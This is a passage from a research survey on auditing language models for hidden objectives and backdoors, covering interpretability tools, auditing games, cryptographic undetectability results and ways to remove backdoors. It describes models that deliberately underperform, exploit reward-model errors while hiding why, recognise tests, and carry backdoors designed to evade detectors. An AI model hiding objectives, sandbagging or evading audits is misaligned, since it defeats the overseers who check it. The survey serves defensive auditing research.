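Sparse autoencoders did seem to help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. If the tool had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur in just under 1% of comparisons, so finding one among 56 models would not be very surprising. The content of the dictionary entries is better evidence that the tool helped. The entries concerned AI governance and criticism of government,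 and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

### Why the dictionaries helped so little

The tool's design could explain the weak results for sparse autoencoders more simply than objectives hidden in superposition would. The tool read one layer while the model processed 50 generic prompts, and an opinion about AI legislation may not be active when nobody has mentioned legislation. The tool also used a dictionary published for the original Llama model, so the dictionary had been trained before anyone planted the behaviours.

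A language model then removed entries that seemed to represent only grammar or formatting, and dropped any token whose active entries did not share a theme. This filtering made the output much easier to read, but it could also have removed a revealing entry that fired among unrelated ones.

In at least one case, the dictionary provided the right clue and the agent didn't use it. The target wrote programs that returned the expected answers to a set of tests instead of solving the problem. The tool reported a closely related dictionary entry, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked whether the target was writing answers to match the tests.

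Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", and it also affected tools that don't use activations. One target became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this behavior directly, but agents mistook it for excessive agreement with the user. Agents that read the summaries also sent the target about a third as many messages of their own as agents that only had chat. Half of these agents used their messages to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were often irrelevant. In two thirds of the runs where agents could ask the model to continue raw text, they never did.

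An auditor can therefore miss an objective because the prompts don't activate it, a dictionary or label doesn't capture it, or the auditor misreads the evidence. AuditBench's success rates don't distinguish between these causes. Comparing probes trained on the activations with probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions, as described earlier, could show whether the dictionary failed to capture the objective, but not whether superposition was the reason. Even the prompting tools, which superposition doesn't affect, did badly on the hardest models.

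### Human auditors

People have done better than these agents on one task and very badly on another. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues summarise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that made a model exploit errors in the scoring used to train it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. A team had 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and classified only one correctly.

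That team missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as underperforming. Linear probes indicated deception in an underperforming model, but they also raised false alarms on honest models with harmless quirks. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

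The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew the answers. The autoencoders looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success under those conditions doesn't show that the team could have won with them. The game had only one team of auditors, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often such an audit would fail. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, adds that the more promising methods require deeper access than outside evaluators often receive.

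### Tools that answer questions about activations

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor has to interpret a list of labelled entries. Some newer tools produce a description directly. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is this model's goal?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. Their prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

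h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations of any strength. The training set had about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the target's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were about which words came just before or after an activation.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, models followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Oracles matched or beat the best existing method of any kind on three of four tasks, although they were not trained on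 activations from fine-tuned models. In AuditBench, an oracle helped the agent on eight of the 14 behaviours.

An oracle's answer can be difficult to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) notes that oracles are hard to evaluate partly because they might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone, which an auditor could have read without an oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that an oracle may also fail to put into words a concept that the activation does contain. An oracle's reply that the model has no hidden goal is therefore weak evidence.

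### Natural language autoencoders

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to an oracle. A natural language autoencoder avoids this because it describes an activation without being asked a specific question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that an oracle learns from questions with known answers, while an autoencoder learns to write descriptions it can use to rebuild the activation.

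Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average error

E‖h − R(z)‖²

Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote. The verbaliser then receives a higher reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions, with a penalty for straying too far from its initial style. Without the initial summaries, some early versions produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

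The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, roughly as much as the public dictionaries discussed earlier. Like those dictionaries, they may miss rare concepts. But their descriptions can use any words, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of entries as a dictionary is. The verbaliser is also nonlinear, so it could in principle separate overlapping features that a simple encoder confuses.

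Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model from the 2025 auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It had been trained on fictional documents about 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It had then learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal the reason. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the autoencoder but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

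A sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer, also on generic text, did not reliably help. It had entries for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fictional documents, but failed with one trained without them. This suggests that the entry was missing mainly because of the training text, not superposition.

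The researchers had some advantages that a blind auditor would lack. They trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. They also built the autoencoder from the suspect model, which had already been trained on the fictional documents. Some of the descriptions may have come from what the verbaliser learned from those documents and not from the activation. That would still be useful to an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

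Repeating the audit could make up for a low success rate. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 94%

But the auditor would have 20 reports, most of them wrong, and no answer key. Each explanation would need a separate test.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to make the method less dependent on the choice of layer. They trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on models with secret words. For six of the words, it did better when given an activation from an earlier layer, which it had never been trained on. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once recovered these six words more often.

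The secret word appeared most often in descriptions of activations from the start of the model's reply, so averaging activations over a longer passage made the word harder to recover. Signs of invented information were spread through the whole invented passage, and averaging helped until the window extended beyond it. An auditor who wants to save computing power by averaging would need to know whether to expect a concentrated signal or a spread-out one.

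### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description can lead to a good reconstruction without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction only tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the activation, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The descriptions do contain false statements. For example, on a line about a rabbit and a carrot, the autoencoder quoted a sentence about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

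Bazzani and Mossing's results support the objection. Scores on all of their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction had improved further, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing when a text was written and what method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem. Rewarding true statements during a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

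Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must rely largely on their meaning rather than treating them as arbitrary codes. Deleting true statements also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so an auditor should give more weight to repeated themes than to specific details.

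The researchers also used descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced references to rabbits with mice, converted both versions into activations and steered the model along the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but argue that the edited text may act like a new instruction. If so, the experiment would show that the activation can influence the rhyme, but not that the original description accurately described a plan.

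The same disagreement affects a more practical use of these tools. Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive behaviour during coding tasks, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in real conversations, although the model never mentioned it. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test might hide its objective. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the activations might represent the prompt's artificial style rather than a belief about being tested.

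In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short function did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. For many cases like this, they asked a language model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

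None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model, with any of the predictors tested. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when changing the prompt altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This helps explain why the tools do better on planted behaviours. When a secret word appears in a description, the auditor can see that it doesn't belong because nobody has mentioned it. The natural mistakes depended on something already in the prompt, so a description that mentions it doesn't look unusual. A hidden objective made from ordinary concepts may be as hard to notice. However, the test was strict because the predictors could read activations but not change them, whereas an auditor could edit the prompt and see what happened.

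### Testing a suspicion by training the model

An auditor who suspects a particular objective can also test how easily the model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should learn to do so everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. They score the result as

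R = (behaviour after training a share of the weights)/(behaviour after training all of them)

This doesn't require the situation that brings out the behaviour or access to activations, so it doesn't matter whether the model stores the objective in superposition.

The researchers first built five models that misbehaved only when the prompt said nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from controls. Training 5% of the weights did distinguish them, even though the training examples contained no mention of reviews.

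They then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, training each on examples that were related to its hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and arguing for the rapid release of powerful models. All seven learned the new behaviour more readily than the original Qwen model did, and the difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change.

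The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A much larger search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

These results are encouraging, but the AuditBench comparison somewhat favoured the method. The researchers had selected models that displayed their behaviours clearly, and the original Qwen model had received no extra training on the same subjects. The suspect models might have learned faster partly because the subjects were familiar. A control trained on those subjects without the hidden behaviour would help rule this out. Kane and colleagues have also not compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit, where the auditor would first have to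 guess which behaviour to test.

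## Results and proofs on concealment designed to defeat audits

Researchers who test an audit method usually plant the backdoors or objectives themselves, and most don't try to hide them from the method. An adaptive attacker knows the method and designs the tampering to evade it. We can't infer much about how often a detector would miss such tampering from its success on backdoors that weren't designed to evade it.

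Suppose a detector catches 490 of 500 backdoored models. It would then miss about 2% of models backdoored in the same ways. But an attacker who can run the detector can keep building models until one passes, then release it. This would take about 50 attempts on average if each had an independent 2% chance of passing, and fewer if the attacker learned from each failure.

Changing the conditions under which a backdoor is planted can be enough to evade a detector. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors that caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. When they changed these conditions for their own backdoors, one detector's accuracy on a hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector that never runs the model, but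 it assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector and leaves robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem.

### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, auditors don't know the trigger or the planted behaviour, some of the models are clean, and some kinds of backdoor appear only in the final evaluation. The published results include the worst result as well as the average.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, met several of these conditions. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), research teams submitted their detectors as finished software, which NIST ran without a network connection on models the teams had never seen. This meant nobody could study a model by hand or adjust a detector partway through. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them clean, and kept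 most of the test models separate from those released for development. This separation mattered because the detectors often overfitted to the released models.

Even a programme of this size covered only a small part of the problem. Only 194 of the models were in the sets built for large language models. The settings for one round of image classifiers allowed about 900 million combinations, and the evaluators could analyse about 300 models. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

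When models are divided at random into training and test sets, both sets contain the same kinds of backdoor, so the test does not show how a detector handles new kinds. An average detection rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind. A detector that catches 99% of the backdoors of each of five kinds and none of a sixth averages 82.5% across the six, but an attacker who knows this will use the sixth.

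The clean models should include harmless fine-tunes like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used. Some alarms on clean models may still point to real faults, since Reese and colleagues also found exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted.

Finally, the test needs an attacker with the knowledge, time and computing power to target the detector being tested. The results should also include how often the backdoor still works.

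### Results against informed attackers

Concealment has worked against several kinds of audit. Training AuditBench's models not to confess made them much harder to audit, and Hughes and colleagues produced some working backdoors whose activations looked normal. In Cui and colleagues' tests, suppressed behaviour returned through the reconstruction error.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that activation-based detectors failed on language models trained to evade them. The paper's method makes small random changes to the weights and checks whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted examples. If the two losses move independently, the model is probably processing the new input differently. The method had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the language-model backdoors, including the disguised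 ones. However, those were disguised to evade activation-based detectors, so this did not test the method against backdoors designed to evade it.

In other experiments, attackers evaded detection only by giving up much of the backdoor's effect. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for models in use, reports an AUROC of 0.92 against an informed attacker whose backdoor remained fully effective. As the attacker pushed detection towards chance, the backdoor's success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, and eventually zero. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that its detector for models that combine images and text still caught 97.5% of backdoored models when the attacker knew the method, and those backdoors worked more than 97.5% of the time.

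*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) built 12 poisoned models to evade its own detector, which still caught seven. The attack became less effective in all 12, with its success rate falling by a median of 56 percentage points and ending below 60% in ten of them. This does not prove that a backdoor must become weaker as it becomes harder to detect, because an attack can also fail when the attacker chooses a poor approach. The attacker in this test did not know the final detection rule, and the paper cautions that the results do not show the detector would resist an attacker trying to evade it.

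### What "undetectable" means

Experiments can only test the attackers that someone has thought of. Cryptographers have therefore tried to prove what any attacker or auditor could achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. An auditor receives a model that is equally likely to be clean or tampered with, and must decide which it is. The auditor's advantage is

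|P(flag | tampered) − P(flag | clean)|

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and guessing has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows, where n is the security parameter, a measure of the problem's scale. The definition covers every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet and tests by auditors who know how the attack works but not its secret random choices.

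The definition has a black-box version, in which the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and a white-box version, in which the auditor also has the complete model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious supplier can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable in the black-box sense. But this particular backdoor is easy to find by inspecting the weights, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

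The white-box theorems from 2022 cover two simple kinds of network with random weights, one using random Fourier features and the other a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem, is hard.

### Finding a sparse direction

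Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which data vary most. Sparse PCA looks for such a direction when it involves only a few coordinates. In the detection problem, the auditor has t samples of d numbers each and must decide between two explanations:

clean: y ~ N(0, I)

hidden direction: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Under the clean explanation, the numbers are independent and each has variance 1. Under the other explanation, the samples have extra variance θ along an unknown direction v, which has only k nonzero coordinates out of d. In the theorems, the data come from the model's weights.

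In one example, 40,960 samples of 4,096 numbers have extra variance of 0.25 along a direction that involves 64 coordinates equally. The table shows how much the extra variance changes three measurements.

| Measurement | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Variance along the hidden direction | 36 |
| Variance of one of its 64 coordinates | 0.6 |
| Total variance of all coordinates | 0.6 |

An auditor who knew the direction could easily detect the signal. Without knowing it, the auditor could look for the direction of greatest variance, as in the spectral method. But with this many samples, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 1.7, which is more than the 1.25 along the hidden direction.

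An auditor who could check every direction that involves 64 coordinates equally would find this one in the data, because chance would rarely produce a variance above 1.21 in any of them. But there are about 10¹⁴² ways to choose 64 coordinates from 4,096, even before counting the choice of sign for each.

The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm can detect the signal when it is weak enough and k is at most about √d, which is 64 here. Nobody has proved this. The main support comes from a similar problem called planted clique, in which someone has secretly linked all the members of a group to one another within a random network. Researchers know of no efficient way to detect the group when it has far fewer than √n of the network's n points. They have shown that an efficient solution to sparse PCA detection in the hard range would also solve planted clique.

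The assumption still allows some advantage at any given size. In the example, flagging data with unusually high total variance gives an advantage of about 0.22. Choudhary and colleagues prove only that the advantage tends to zero as the network widens, which they acknowledge is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard. Eggen and colleagues make the same point about the 2022 theorem for ReLU networks. The difference could matter to an auditor who examines many models from one supplier. With an advantage of 0.22 per model, about 30 models would usually be enough to distinguish a supplier who tampers with all of them from one who tampers with none. If the advantage were negligible, the auditor would need an unmanageable number of models.

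The theorems don't imply that superposition makes a backdoor computationally hard to find. Sparse PCA does resemble superposition, in that one direction among a great many carries the signal and anyone who knows the direction can read it easily. But the theorems concern weights, which give the auditor a fixed amount of data. Superposition concerns activations, and the auditor can produce more of those by running more text. The trigger in the earlier worked example also shifts the average activation, so a few dozen triggered prompts reveal its direction, whereas the extra variance in sparse PCA leaves the average unchanged. The theorems also rely on the supplier choosing a direction at random and keeping it secret, which does not happen in ordinary training.

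### How far the 2026 theorem reaches

The 2026 theorem covers image classifiers that end in fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language models, which take tokens rather than pixels as input.

The choice of clean models also limits the result. The proof compares tampered models with clean models whose weights contain added random noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy copies behave like the originals, so any sound detector must accept them. This reply is reasonable if the auditor's job is to judge behaviour, but an auditor who holds the original weights can use a stricter rule and reject any copy that differs from them. For that auditor, the theorem implies only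 that there is no efficient way to determine whether the change is harmless noise or a backdoor.

The noisy copies also don't behave exactly like the originals. The proof covers inputs that the original classifies by a wide enough margin, and in the experiments the copies and originals agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of inputs. The differences probably don't matter much, since the noise hardly changed how often the trigger worked on a clean model.

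The experiments raise a more serious doubt about whether the guarantee holds in practice. Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors on ten tampered models and ten noisy clean ones in each of nine settings. They report an average advantage of 0.12, which they describe as close to guessing. One detector, UNICORN, did somewhat better than guessing, flagging 28 of 90 tampered models and 15 of 90 clean ones.

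A simple accuracy test would have done much better in some settings. On a set of house-number photographs, tampered ResNet-18 networks classified 85.2% of clean images correctly on average, while the noisy clean versions averaged 94.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have identified most of the tampered networks. The test would have been weaker for vision transformers, whose accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it describes what happens as networks grow without limit, but they do mean that its guarantee does not hold for all the models in the experiments.

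Eggen and colleagues report another backdoor for image classifiers, which none of five established defences could neutralise without making the model unusable. They conjecture that it is undetectable but don't prove it.

### When defence is possible

Defenders have an easier task while a model is in use, because they can examine the suspicious input as well as the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case as a game. The attacker chooses a function f, then receives a trigger x* drawn at random from the possible inputs. The attacker must then produce a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must work out which.

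The random trigger is what makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could arrange for the clean and backdoored cases to look the same, and the defender could only guess. With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

F is the class of functions to which f and f* belong. Its VC dimension, VC(F), is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Θ omits a constant factor. The defender is therefore almost certain to succeed if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

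This works because a class with a low VC dimension can accommodate few arbitrary exceptions. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those examples, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. With at most 1/(5ε) examples, the chance that the backdoor changes any of the labels is at most one in five, so the new function usually reproduces the clean behaviour. The defender repeats the process with new examples and takes a majority vote.

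The method is far from practical for a language model. The proof's bound requires about 900 fresh functions to bring one source of error below 1%, and each would be a new language model. A network with eight billion parameters probably has a VC dimension in the billions or higher, so ε would have to be far below one in a billion. A long trigger phrase could easily be that rare, but a hidden objective that affects many answers would not be.

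The result changes when the defence must be computationally efficient. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, efficient defence is impossible for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, even when the defender has the triggered input. This is because the attacker can obfuscate such a circuit, rewriting it so that its structure reveals nothing useful beyond its behaviour. They think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation, but that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. Superposition may be one source of this looser obfuscation.

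Defenders are better off against attackers who can only poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the labels of training examples can't give a trigger rule cryptographic protection. Such an attacker can only plant a rule that training can learn from the attacker's examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training.

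Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the easier rule, and both stayed at chance for the harder one. This is reassuring about poisoned data, but the defender needs examples labelled as triggered or not, which a blind auditor doesn't have. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a model has a backdoor.

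Defence can sometimes take much less computation than learning. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf 20 or more steps down. If a backdoor changes the answer on fewer than one input in 10¹⁵, the trigger will almost always reach a leaf at least 30 steps down. The defender can detect the trigger by counting the steps that input takes, without training data or a new tree.

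They call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its answer. Inspecting a network's activations is a similar approach, but it can fail if the auditor looks only at individual parts. In another of their examples, two logical formulas disagree on a single input, yet every component of the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no component receives an unusual combination when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes a part that is active on the trigger and almost no other input.

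Hidden objectives fit this theory less well. An objective that arises during training has no randomly chosen trigger, and a new model trained similarly might acquire the same objective. Christiano and colleagues suggest that information about how the model was made could help the defender overcome obfuscation. In their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the original function could easily detect the trigger.

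## Repair and proof of origin when detection is inconclusive

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious may still be unable to rule out tampering, because for some kinds of model no efficient test can. The auditor can then try to disable any backdoor that might be present, or investigate who produced the weights and how. Neither approach requires finding a feature hidden in superposition.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

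Washing your hands removes germs that you can't see, and does no harm if there are none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to explain how a defender could remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect. The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round to zero after some maximum, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

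C(x, y) = P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The u cancels out. At least one of the three calls to P returns a wrong answer about 39% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 different values of u is wrong only about 1% of the time. The user never learns which sums P gets wrong. An attacker who corrupted P's answer to one particular sum would gain nothing, because C almost never calls P on that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a definition of secure repair. The defender chooses a distribution of clean models, such as those that honest training would produce. For any suspect model that is accurate on average, which the defender can measure, the repaired model must be accurate and almost indistinguishable from a random draw from that distribution. Security depends on the assumption that the task's true answers follow a known kind of pattern. The paper covers three kinds, all with inputs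 spread evenly over their range.

| Pattern in the true answers | What the defender gets | Clean examples needed | How accurate the suspect must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large Fourier terms, each at least τ | A whole clean model | A number that grows as τ shrinks | Average squared error of at most (τ/6)² |
| Linear in n inputs | A clean answer to one input at a time | None | Within δ/20n on most inputs, for answers within δ |
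| Polynomial of degree d in n inputs | A clean answer to one input at a time | None | Within δ divided by about (nd²)ᵈ on most inputs |

In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the input in question. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so the suspect model probably answers both correctly. The defender extends the line through the two answers to the input, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median. This procedure magnifies small errors. With 100 inputs, the suspect model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 for the repaired answer to be accurate to within 1. A second version, which uses some clean examples and assumes that the noise in the true answers is harmless, magnifies errors considerably less.

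Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, called Fourier terms. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which terms matter, then estimates their weights from clean examples and discards the model. An attacker can't add or hide a large term without making the suspect model noticeably less accurate.

This class includes shallow decision trees. For a tree of depth 10 with 1,024 inputs, the standard method of learning from scratch has a running time that scales with a number around 10³⁰, while repair is feasible in principle. But the theorem applies only if the suspect is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. To confirm such a low error rate, the defender would need to test the suspect on more than 100 million labelled examples and find no errors.

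None of this applies to a language model yet. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the answers to different inputs are unrelated, repair takes no less work than learning from scratch, and nobody has shown that answers in open-ended text are related in a suitable way. The familiar alternative of averaging the model's answers to slightly altered versions of an input does not give the same protection, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all nearby inputs.

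### Further training

The usual remedy is more training, but Anthropic's 2024 work on sleeper agents showed that this can fail. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work as showing that backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The last of these may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in which some backdoors almost disappeared after one round of renewed safety training, while others survived several rounds.

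More recent work suggests that a defender can do better by unlearning a backdoor whose trigger is known. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. The triggers were phrases of three unrelated words that changed the language, tone or capitalisation of the output, or made the model write a fixed sentence. Training Llama 3.1 8B for 20 steps on clean web text, about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors intact.

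The researchers then put one of the triggers into 1% of the texts, followed by the normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore that trigger, and often others too. For example, unlearning the German trigger also disabled the French one, but unlearning the trigger for "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the French one. The two fixed-sentence backdoors remained almost fully effective when the researchers targeted any of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues report no harm to performance on standard benchmarks.

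A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an unknown one as well. Huang and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B that use tools such as email and online banking. In 115 experiments, they planted one backdoor to represent the attacker's and then another to represent the defender's. Planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's in about 56% of cases, weakened it in 10%, and left it intact in 15%. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's backdoor.

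The researchers then trained the models to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. In one version, the model carried out the user's task, and the attacker's backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model reported detecting the trigger and declined to act on it, and the success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Across both versions, five of 40 runs failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 25%. The first version also reduced success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, from a baseline that ranged from only 50% to 69%.

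The repaired model may still recognise the attacker's trigger. In one example, the model behaved normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten its intermediate layers promoted most strongly. Later training might therefore reconnect the trigger to a harmful action. A probe might also detect the trigger after repair, so a positive reading wouldn't prove that the repair had failed.

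Another method targets components that many backdoors share. Antipov (2026) describes it in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report. To find these components, researchers plant different backdoors in copies of the suspect model and compare them with control copies. They then suppress the shared components and briefly train the model on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. This requires neither the trigger nor a clean reference. The article reports success against several kinds of backdoor but gives no figures for the loss of ability.

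### Ablation during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to prevent backdoors from forming. They used concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations during training, so that the model has less opportunity to build new behaviour on them. They removed the directions of the five dictionary entries they had found to be shared by several backdoors.

On Qwen3-8B, ablation reduced the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%. Another backdoor made the model give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country. Ablation reduced its success rate from 89% to 2% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 32% to 29% on Gemma 3 4B. Backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests were also harder to prevent, perhaps because they use the same components as legitimate refusals.

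To check for lost ability, the researchers gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows average scores across five backdoors.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 25.0% | 24.7% |

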